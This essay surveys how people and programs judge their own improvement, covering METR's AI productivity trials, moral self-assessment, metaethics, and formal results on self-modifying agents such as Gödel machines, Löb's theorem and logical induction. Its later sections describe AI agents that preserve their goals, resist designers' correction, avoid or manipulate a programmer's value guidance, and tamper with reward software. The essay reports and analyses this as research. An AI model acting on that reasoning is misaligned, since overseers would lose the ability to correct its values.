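*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The table converts the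 results into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Time with AI allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Result of the trial | 119 minutes |

The developers still thought that AI had reduced the time they spent by a fifth, when it had increased it by about that much. They had reported the task times that contradicted this belief themselves. But each time covered only one task, and the slowdown appears only when someone compares the two sets of tasks.

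The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, so they weren't generally bad at estimating, but they misjudged how much difference the tool made. Vanity can't be the whole explanation, because the outside experts, who weren't judging their own work, were even further out. Like the students on the study-skills course, the developers and the experts may have relied on a shared belief that this sort of help works. Some developers also found work easier with AI, and may have taken this to mean they were working faster.

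Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown. The developers knew their large, mature projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The plausible range for the slowdown was also wide, from 2% to 39%, and the tools have improved a great deal since early 2025.

METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, the original developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The plausible range was 38% less to 9% more for the original developers and 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

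METR thinks AI probably saved more time than the trial showed, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five and make no difference to the rest, it would save her 25% overall. But if she holds back the first five, the trial will show no saving. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

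The second trial should therefore change our view of the tools more than our view of self-judgement. It gives no reason to think programmers have become better at estimating how much AI helps them.

In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because people can quickly do many extra tasks that aren't worth much. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

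METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew about the first trial, which would make them more responsive to a warning than the students in the blind-spot studies. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less in their jobs. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

### Becoming a better person

People who want to know whether they have become morally better have no record, such as grades or task times, to check. They are also likely to start with a high opinion of themselves. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked 270 people recruited online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, using a scale from 1 to 7. For honesty, participants gave themselves a mean rating of about 5.9 and the average person about 4.4.

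Some of this gap is reasonable, since people know less about strangers and may cautiously rate them near the middle of the scale. But nearly everyone rated themselves similarly high on moral traits, so each person's self-rating was a good guide to how others saw themselves. Tappin and McKay used this similarity to estimate how much of each person's gap caution could justify. By their measure, 90% of people inflated their moral traits by more than that, compared with 81% for traits such as competence and 50% for sociability.

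Tappin and McKay compared people's ratings with other people's ratings of themselves, not with anyone's behaviour, so they can't tell who is less honest than they think they are. They found a double standard. People have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as being moral, and they use it generously for themselves but not for others. Even that may be sensible, because trusting a dishonest stranger can do more harm than distrusting an honest one.

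Moral change is hard to judge because people disagree about what counts as better. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked participants about people who had changed. Participants were more likely to think a change revealed the person's "true self" if they considered it a change for the better. Liberals were more likely to see the true self in changes towards liberal values, and conservatives in changes towards conservative ones.

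These judgements were about other people, but people may well think of themselves in the same way. Wright and colleagues suggest that people may see self-help as uncovering who they always could have been, which would explain how they can believe in it and still think that personality hardly changes. Someone who thinks like this has little reason to ask whether her new values are better than her old ones, because she thinks the old ones were never fully hers.

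A person could check whether she lies less than she used to by reading an old diary or asking her friends. But suppose she used to put loyalty before honesty and now does the reverse. She has improved by her present values, and she would also have called the opposite change an improvement. Her verdict therefore doesn't show whether she has improved, and there is no neutral standard to check it against.

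## By what standard can an agent judge its own values?

Even with perfect measurements, a program can be in the same position as the person who came to put honesty before loyalty. Suppose a program writes technical reports and scores its own conduct out of 10 for honesty (how fully it discloses mistakes and doubts) and for output (how much work it finishes). The old version weights honesty at 0.7 and output at 0.3. It checks everything and mentions every doubt, so it scores 9 for honesty and 4 for output. Its successor reverses the weights, works fast and leaves out most of the caveats, so it scores 4 for honesty and 9 for output.

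| Weights (honesty, output) | Rating of the old version's policy | Rating of the new version's policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version's (0.7, 0.3) | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| New version's (0.3, 0.7) | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Equal (0.5, 0.5) | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Each version rates itself 7.5 and the other 5.5, although they agree on all four scores. Neither version's preference depends on which policy is its own, so both verdicts would stay the same if someone covered the names, as with Ines's and Omar's exam papers. The two versions therefore disagree even though both are impartial and accurate about the facts.

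Equal weights produce a tie, but they aren't neutral. They are a third set of weights, which neither version has any reason to accept, and the result depends on the units of each score. If the program scored output out of 20, the 4 and the 9 would become 8 and 18, and equal weights would favour the new version by 11 to 8.5.

Some changes avoid the problem. A policy that scored 8 for both honesty and output would score 8 overall under any weights that add up to 1, so both versions of the agent would prefer it to their own policies. When no such policy exists, the agent needs a standard for judging the weights themselves. Philosophers have suggested the agent's present values, the coherence of those values, the judgement of someone better informed or more impartial, and moral truths that hold whatever anyone values.

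### Present values

An agent could use the values it has now. Humans can find fault with themselves by this standard, because people disapprove of some of their own desires. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, to do something, from second-order desires, to have certain desires or to act on them. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. Frankfurt thought such a person could truthfully say that the force moving him to take the drug was not his own. The addict can therefore judge, by his own standard, that he would be better off without the craving.

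But a second-order desire is still only a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should overrule the craving. A woman with harsh parents might wish that she never wanted to rest, and she might be better off without that wish. She could ask whether she wants to have it, but her answer would be another desire, open to the same question. Frankfurt replied that a person can end this series of questions by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. That explains how people stop asking, but it doesn't show that the desire is a good one, since a fanatic can commit just as decisively.

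Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), gives reflection more authority. She argues that a person who is aware of a desire cannot help asking whether it gives her a reason to act, and that it does if it survives reflection. Approving of one's own values after examining them is called reflective endorsement. G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso might examine his code of loyalty and revenge and endorse it wholeheartedly. Korsgaard replied that he hasn't reflected far enough. In her view, anyone who values anything must value his own humanity, meaning his capacity to act for reasons, and must therefore value it in other people as well. If she is right, reflection rules out some values for every human and perhaps for every reasoner. Many philosophers doubt that valuing one's own humanity requires valuing anyone else's.

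Reflective endorsement helps even less with the report-writing program. If either version evaluates whether to keep its weights, it repeats the calculation and scores them 7.5 against 5.5 for the alternative. It will always endorse its own weights, just as the forecasters each expect their own forecast to score best. The test can help an agent whose values conflict, but it can't choose between two agents whose values are each consistent.

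### Coherence

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes a way of making values fit together. A person starts with judgements she is confident about and looks for principles that explain them. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises one of them. For example, she may believe that lying is always wrong and also that she was right to lie to a violent man about where her friend was hiding. She could add an exception to the principle or decide that the lie was wrong. When no conflicts remain, she has reached what Rawls calls reflective equilibrium.

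An agent's incoherent preferences can be bad by its own standards. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive round the three cities for ever, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better.

But coherence doesn't narrow the choice much. Of the eight possible sets of pairwise preferences among these three cities, two are circular and six are consistent rankings, some with Chicago first and some with it last. Both versions of the report-writing program are also coherent.

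The forum post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes another danger. A person who seeks equilibrium stops when she no longer wants to change her moral views, so in the post's words "the morality judges itself". She may reach that point by mistake, for instance by dropping either the preservation of human cultures or individual freedom because that is much easier than balancing the two. She is then unlikely to take up the dropped value again, because none of her remaining values gives her a reason to. Similarly, if the program sets the weight on honesty to zero, it will never again face a choice between honesty and output, and its values will be simpler and no less consistent.

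Rawls partly answered this by not relying on coherence alone. He wanted people to begin with judgements made calmly and without a personal stake, such as the judgement that slavery is unjust, and to count these against any principle that conflicts with them. He and later philosophers also favoured "wide" reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their views with rival moral theories and the arguments for them. Both requirements make it harder to abandon a value merely because it is inconvenient. But they also make the result depend more on the starting judgements, and people in many past societies calmly judged that slavery was natural.

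### What a better judge would want

A person's own judgements may rest on ignorance or self-interest, so another approach is to ask what somebody without those faults would approve of. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described an "ideal observer" who knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal interests or emotional attachments in the matter, and is consistent but otherwise a normal person. On this theory, calling an act right means that such an observer would approve of it.

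A related view replaces the observer with an improved version of the agent. It holds that a person should value whatever she would value if she knew much more and had thought about it carefully. This explains some ordinary mistakes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a man who wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a simple robot that feels nothing. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way.

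Carlsmith, however, doubts that each person has just one improved self. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or faulty reasoning but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist may regard it as a kind of brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she will say that it opened her eyes. Whether her improved self is an egoist may depend on whether it has read the novel. Even if it has read every book, its values may depend on the order in which it read them.

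An improved self might also be very unlike the original. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with tiny machines that compute something it cannot explain to him. The present Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, but the larger version says that would be a terrible mistake. The larger version may have understood something wonderful or gone badly wrong, and on this view of value, no separate truth about value could settle which.

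People could use their present attitudes to choose a method for improving their values, but then they couldn't be mistaken about the method. They could instead use the attitudes of their improved selves, but they would first need to know which of their possible selves were improved. An improved self's approval of the method that produced it isn't enough, because successful brainwashing could produce someone who approved of brainwashing.

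Carlsmith considers the possibility that most reasonable methods lead to similar values, and points out that even limited agreement is useful. He can be fairly confident that he shouldn't devote his life to eating bricks, because hardly any plausible version of him would. He suggests treating imagined selves as advisers and accepting that a person must sometimes choose her values with no further standard for getting them right. That seems sensible, but it means giving up the hope that an ideal judge could decide between weights such as 0.7 and 0.3. Firth's observer would know exactly how honest and productive each version of the program was, but would still have to care about honesty and output in some proportion.

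### Choices that change the chooser

Some decisions force people to choose between the values of an earlier and a later self. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also change what she cares about most.

Suppose a woman rates a life without children 7 and a life with a child 4. If she had a child, she would come to rate them 3 and 9. If she didn't, her ratings would stay as they are. Whatever she does, she will later think she was right, so she can't use her later approval to decide. She can't simply rely on her present ratings either if, as Paul argues, she doesn't yet know what being a parent would be like for her.

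Asking parents may not settle whether to have a child. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All the vampires say they love it and would never go back, but they are judging with a vampire's tastes. Their testimony is good evidence that a person who accepted would enjoy being a vampire, but much weaker evidence that the person should accept.

Paul suggests that people can choose rationally in such cases by asking whether they want to discover what the new life and its new preferences would be like. This fits how some people think about having children. But someone might be curious about how a dangerous drug would change her, and most of us would want her to have reasons besides curiosity for taking it.

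The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that the chooser take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. In the example, if she counts only her present self and the parent she might become, and weights them equally, a childless life scores (7 + 3)/2 = 5 and parenthood scores (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. But if her present self gets 80% of the weight, a childless life scores 6.2 and parenthood scores 5. Pettigrew's method makes the weights explicit, but she must still choose them, and her selves may disagree about that too.

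Unlike the woman, the program can calculate exactly what its successor will do and how the successor will rate it. The two versions still disagree, so better foresight would solve only part of Paul's problem.

### Moral truth

A moral realist would say that all these standards are the wrong ones. If there are facts about how much honesty matters, one version of the program may be mistaken about them, however coherent and content it is. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) defines realism as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. By this definition, someone who thinks that reflective equilibrium determines what is valuable is not a realist, even if she accepts that people can be wrong about their own reasons.

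Street argues that realism fits badly with evolution. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. Nearly everyone thinks it is good to survive, to look after one's children and to return favours, and creatures that thought the opposite would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to have simple versions of the same tendencies. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in:

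- If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were right. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer.
- If selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truths, realists are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks a rival explanation is better. Ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not caring for children was good, so the truths add nothing to the explanation.

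People who think value depends on our attitudes don't need such a coincidence. Street acknowledges that the evolutionary claims are partly speculative and says the argument depends on their being roughly correct.

One realist answer, *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015), defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Another comes from Derek Parfit, who held that selection gave humans a general ability to respond to reasons, which they can use to recognise moral truths much as they recognise mathematical ones. Street answers this kind of reply by arguing that reflection has to start from values we already hold, which selection has also influenced.

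Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain why our values match moral truths, and offers an explanation that doesn't require our ancestors to have perceived those truths. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing things that promote survival, so many of their values were roughly right. The goodness of survival thus explains the match, and reflection can then improve it.

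Enoch's explanation starts from a claim about value, so it is circular, much like Alston's argument that perception is reliable. That may be acceptable if every defence of our basic faculties is circular. However, an agent shaped by a different process could make a parallel argument. A program trained to maximise a factory's output, for example, could assume that output is good and conclude that its training had led it towards the right values. Such an argument can show that an agent's trust in its own values is consistent, but not which agent an outsider should believe.

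Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that Street's dilemma poses no new problem for realists. The argument starts with a claim, roughly that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, evolution led us towards the truth by making us like pleasure and dislike pain. If it is false, many of our values are mistaken, and a sceptical conclusion is correct. The realist has an answer in either case, but the argument doesn't show which one applies.

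Enoch also has a positive argument for realism. As Worsnip explains it, we are justified in believing in some things because we can't explain the world without them, and Enoch thinks we are likewise justified in believing in moral and other normative truths because we can't deliberate without them. Someone deciding what to do assumes there is an answer to find. But it is less clear that needing an assumption gives us some reason to think it is true, as a theory's ability to explain the evidence does.

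Even if moral truths exist, an agent may not follow them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. Bostrom doesn't dispute Parfit's view that this preference is irrational, but points out that the man could still be very good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, an AI system might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty a person needs to understand moral facts.

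*The Superwisdom Thesis* depends on advanced systems converging on good values. The orthogonality thesis is a serious problem for this view because it implies that an intelligent agent could have bad goals, even if such an agent is unlikely. Skill at planning therefore doesn't guarantee convergence.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, goes further and argues that knowing mind-independent truths about what we ought to do wouldn't settle what to do. The new version of the program might accept as a fact that honesty deserves a weight of 0.7 and still have to decide whether to act on it.

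### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would judge a change to its goals by the goals it already has. An agent that loves books, for example, would try to stop anyone from giving it the goal of burning them, because it would expect fewer books to survive. He concludes that such systems will protect their utility functions, the rules that assign a score to each possible outcome.

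He mentions three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own contents, for instance by rewarding the agent for having a different one. The function might take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it expects never to use. Or the agent might adopt a desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attacks. Bostrom adds that an agent might already want to become, say, more compassionate, as many people do. In all these cases except perhaps the first, the agent still uses its existing goals to decide that it would be better to change them.

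Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when Omohundro's argument holds. In simplified form, suppose an agent estimates the value of a possible change to itself as

*V* = E[*u*(*h*₁) + *γu*(*h*₂) + *γ*²*u*(*h*₃) + …],

where *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the histories it expects at each future step, *u* is the utility function that scores them, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. E stands for the expected value, or probability-weighted average. The result depends on which utility function the agent puts into this formula and which policy it expects to follow.

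Suppose the old version of the report-writing program can keep its weights, reverse them, or replace them with a rule that gives every outcome 10 out of 10. Under that rule it would have no reason to work, so we assume it would do nothing and score zero for both honesty and output. The table gives its average rating per step under three ways of using the formula.

| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Expects to follow | Keep weights | Reverse weights | Always give 10 |
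| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | New values | New policy | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present values | Present policy | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Realistic | Present values | New policy | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the "hedonistic" agent will change its values so that any outcome satisfies it, whichever policy it expects to follow. The "ignorant" agent doesn't realise that changing itself will alter its behaviour, so it is indifferent between changing and staying the same, and may damage itself by accident. Only the "realistic" agent, which foresees the effects of a change and scores them by its present values, has a reason to keep its weights.

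Their main theorem is that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy by its present values will never switch to a policy that acts worse by those values. If a successor would do worse in some situation that might arise, choosing it would lower the agent's expected score, so the agent won't choose it. Any successor it does choose will act just as well by the original values, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's choices. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

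The theorem assumes that the agent knows what every change would do, but this would be hard for a real program to prove about a complicated successor. It also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess program wouldn't replace its goal of getting a high reward, but it might tamper with the chessboard software that issues the reward.

The theorem applies whether or not the original values are good. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers specified the wrong goal, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. The reasoning that leads the honest old version to keep its values would also lead the careless new version to keep its own.

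The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws a similar conclusion about AI systems with messier goals. It argues that an AI will fix its flaws "according to its current conception" of what a flaw is. For example, an AI that starts out with something like human curiosity might replace it with an efficient calculation of how useful each piece of information would be. The AI would count this as a repair, even if a person might think it a loss. The website also argues that an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to care about it either, so higher-order desires of Frankfurt's kind would not lead it to start caring.

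This is a good reason not to expect self-correction to make an AI kind, but it doesn't show that an AI's values must be bad, because an agent with humane values would judge changes by those values too. A separate argument on the website is that humane values are unlikely to arise by default. An agent with a jumble of conflicting drives may not be able to protect its values in the way Omohundro describes, since it would first have to decide what they were. Bostrom suggests that humans may let their final goals drift partly because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

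### How an agent could bias its own moral education

Designers could instead build an agent that is unsure of its values and learns them from people. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) explains how such an agent might avoid or manipulate the learning process.

His example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, is an agent that sees a 50% chance that it should bake cakes and a 50% chance that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer first, and it would fully believe the answer. Each cake is worth one point if it should bake cakes, and each death is worth one point if it should kill people.

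Suppose the agent judges everything by its present, divided values:

- If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
- If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake, worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, or causing three deaths, worth 1.5. The average is 1.

So it doesn't ask. The agent can correct this mistake by scoring each outcome with the values it would have learned. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, because after asking, the agent always does what it believes is right.

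That repair doesn't always work. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will keep its divided values, cause three deaths and score 1.5. It therefore prefers not to ask. If it could have made three cakes but caused only one death, it would have been eager to ask, and might have tried to make sure that the programmer said "cake". Similarly, a person who suspects that a book about farming would persuade her to give up meat may decide not to read it.

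Armstrong proposes a rule to prevent this, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics". If *P*(*C*(*u*)) is the probability that the agent gives to utility function *u* being the correct one, then for every action *a*,

E[*P*(*C*(*u*) | *a*)] = *P*(*C*(*u*)).

The agent's actions must not change the probability that it expects, on average, to end up giving to any set of values. The agent can still learn, because its probability may go from 50% to either 0% or 100%, as long as it thinks the two equally likely. But if it already knows that the programmer will say "cake", it must already be certain that cakes are what matters, so it gains nothing by avoiding the conversation.

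The rule needs one more addition. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to make, but will find out before it acts. It can make three of the easier thing or one of the harder. If the programmer is going to say "the right one is whichever is harder", the agent will score 1 if it listens, and 1.5 if it doesn't. It will therefore want not to hear this, even though the message favours neither cakes nor deaths on average. Armstrong's full rule requires the same balance given any fact *h* that the agent might learn:

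E[*P*(*C*(*u*) | *h*, *a*)] = *P*(*C*(*u*) | *h*).

He admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that obeys this rule, and that the rule may be too strict to be useful.

Armstrong's learner has to judge its later actions by its later values, whereas a realistic agent judges everything by its present ones. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will want to switch off any learning that changes its utility function. One way to reconcile the two is to give the agent a fixed goal, such as doing whatever the programmer considers right, and let it learn only what that goal requires. The agent could then protect its goal and still want to learn. But it would be relying on the programmer's values, and it would still need a way to stop itself from influencing the programmer's answers.

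Armstrong also offers a more direct method, which makes the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from utility function *u* to utility function *v*, its new score is, leaving out a constant,

*v* − E(*v*) + E(*u*),

where E(*v*) is what it expects to score by *v* after the switch and E(*u*) is what it would have expected to score by *u* without it. If the report-writing program switched to the rule that always gives 10, it would get 10 − 10 + 7.5 = 7.5, exactly what it would have expected if it had kept its weights. It therefore has no reason to seek the change or to resist it.

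Before the switch, this indifference leads the agent to sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values. The agent may also have no motive to maintain the part of itself that lets people update its values. The method also doesn't help anyone decide which values to teach it, which Armstrong calls the much bigger part of the problem.

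## What has been proved about programs that judge their own improvement?

Even after someone has chosen a program's values and written them down as an exact utility function, the program still has to work out whether a rewritten version of itself would score higher. Logicians and computer scientists have proved several results about when a program can do this.

### A program that waits for a proof

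The best-known design is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) describes in *Gödel Machines*. One part of the machine deals with the outside world while another searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. It installs a rewrite of its own code when it finds a proof that doing so now would bring higher expected utility than carrying on as it is. The rewrite may replace any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

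While the machine keeps its present program, it also keeps searching for rewrites, so it doesn't necessarily install the first improvement it finds. Suppose the present program would be worth 50 if it never changed, and rewrite A is worth 60. Tomorrow the search would find rewrite B, worth 79 after allowing for the delay, but installing A would rule B out. Keeping the present program for now is then worth 79, so the statement that installing A is better is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber's main theorem is the general result that any rewrite the machine installs has higher utility than waiting for an alternative.

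Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still be false. In one of his examples it is 8 p.m., the machine has no food and the shops close at 8.30. It can prove that it should change its plans and set off now without first working out the best route. If the shops actually close at 8, the proof is still valid but the trip is wasted. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about an environment rest on an assumed prior and so are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Schmidhuber partly agrees, accepting that no theorem is certain on real, error-prone hardware.

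A Gödel machine also takes its utility function as given. It can change the function only after proving that the change is better according to the old one, much like the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe. If the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as quickly as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the search for proofs, because that is an improvement according to its own utility function.

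Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement, will always miss some improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that covers basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. A rewrite may therefore be better even though the machine can never prove it, and other rewrites may have proofs that are too long for it to find. This doesn't trouble Schmidhuber, who thinks that humans can't do much about an improvement without a proof either. But people often try a change without proof and see whether it works, and some later AI systems use tests instead of proofs.

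### Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

Before replacing its proof searcher, a Gödel machine has to reason about whether the new searcher's conclusions will be true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this hard.

Let *T* be a proof system that covers basic arithmetic and can express statements about its own proofs. Anyone who trusts *T* will accept, for every statement *P*, that if *T* proves *P* then *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this implication only if it can prove *P*. So if *T* could prove the implication for every *P*, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

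Suppose *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*". The argument then runs as follows:

1. *T* can work out what would happen if it proved *S*. Because it can check its own proofs, it would also prove that it had proved *S*.
2. *S* amounts to "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*", so *T* could combine the two results and prove *P*.
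3. By assumption, *T* accepts that if it proves *P*, then *P* is true. So it has now shown that if it proves *S*, then *P*.
4. That conclusion is equivalent to *S*, so *T* has proved *S*.
5. *T* can confirm that it has proved *S*, and *P* follows from step 3.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, applies the theorem to programs that build their own successors. LessWrong's page *tiling agents* defines "tiling" as an agent creating a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. Suppose a program acts only after proving in *T* that the action is safe, and it considers installing a faster program that follows the same rule.

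1. The new program will take an action *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is safe.
2. To approve the new program, the old one must get from this to the conclusion that *b* really is safe.
3. It therefore has to prove in *T* that if *T* proves *b* safe, then *b* is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only if *T* already proves that *b* is safe.

The old program would have to prove in advance that each action its successor might take is individually safe. That defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work out things the old program can't.

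This obstacle is no reason to think that the successor is worse or that the old program should stay as it is. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the old program can't prove the soundness of its present reasoning either. Both programs use the same proof system and are reliable if that system is sound, but the old program can't prove this from inside the system. Alston found a similar circularity in arguments for the reliability of perception, but here even the circular argument is unavailable, because a consistent *T* can't produce it.

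The simplest remedy is to give each program a stronger system than its successor. Let *T*₁ be *T* plus the principle that whatever *T* proves is true, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same principle about *T*₁, and so on. A program that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉. But each successor has a weaker system than the program that built it, so the sequence of systems runs out after 100 replacements.

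According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can provably justify activating the next and none falls below an initial level of strength. The paper also considers restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. For example, a machine that can't rewrite its proof checker never has to approve a new one, but it also can't repair faults in the one it has.

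Another remedy is to change the logic. Löb's argument needs three conditions: *T* must prove the consequences of what it proves, it must be able to verify its own proofs, and it must be able to prove that its theorems are provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agents in game theory and computer science rest, meet these conditions. They become inconsistent once the agent can form self-referential sentences like *S*. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem and claims they still give a defensible model of human-like knowledge and belief.

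### Trust without proof

A reasoner that works with probabilities doesn't need to prove that its successor is always right. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem therefore doesn't block such a reasoner. In a comment on the LessWrong post *seeking collaborators*, a researcher says they are giving up on the Löbian approach because probabilistic results look strong enough and need less suspicious solutions.

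Demski and colleagues sketch some results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They assume that an agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how its code works. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses its entire plan at the start never strictly prefers a plan that involves changing itself, because another plan always produces the same behaviour without the change and is equally good.

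This agent hardly needs to trust a successor, though, because it makes every decision in advance. An agent that decides one step at a time has to guess what it will do at the other steps. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability *q*, it expects pressing green to earn 10*q* dollars on average and pressing red to earn 5(1 − *q*). It will press red whenever *q* is below one third, although pressing green both times would earn more.

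Demski and colleagues can rule out self-modification for this kind of agent by assuming that it never gets stuck like this. But they find the assumption unsatisfying, because the agent then trusts itself only through "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They then look for narrower assumptions, and call all these results preliminary.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a more developed account of self-trust for beliefs. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, before anyone has proved or refuted them. An ordinary Bayesian can't do this, because the laws of probability require her to be as sure of every theorem as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

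"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 20% means that anyone may buy or sell a share for 20 cents. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no reasonably fast program that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at the reasoner's prices. Suppose a reasoner keeps giving a 20% probability to each far-off digit of π being a 7. About one in ten of those digits will be a 7, so a trader who sells a share in each statement will make an average of 10 cents per share. A logical inductor has to stop offering such trades, and its prices for these statements settle at about 10 cents.

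Self-trust follows from the same rule. If *P*ₙ(*φ*) is the probability that the inductor gives to a statement *φ* on day *n*, and *m* is a later day, then roughly

*P*ₙ(*φ* | *P*ₘ(*φ*) ≥ *p*) ≳ *p*,

where "≳" means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes as *n* grows". So if the inductor supposes that it will later be at least 95% confident in a statement, it is already about 95% confident or more on that supposition. If it were only 80% confident, a trader could in effect buy at 80 cents, on condition that the later price reached 95, and then sell at a profit.

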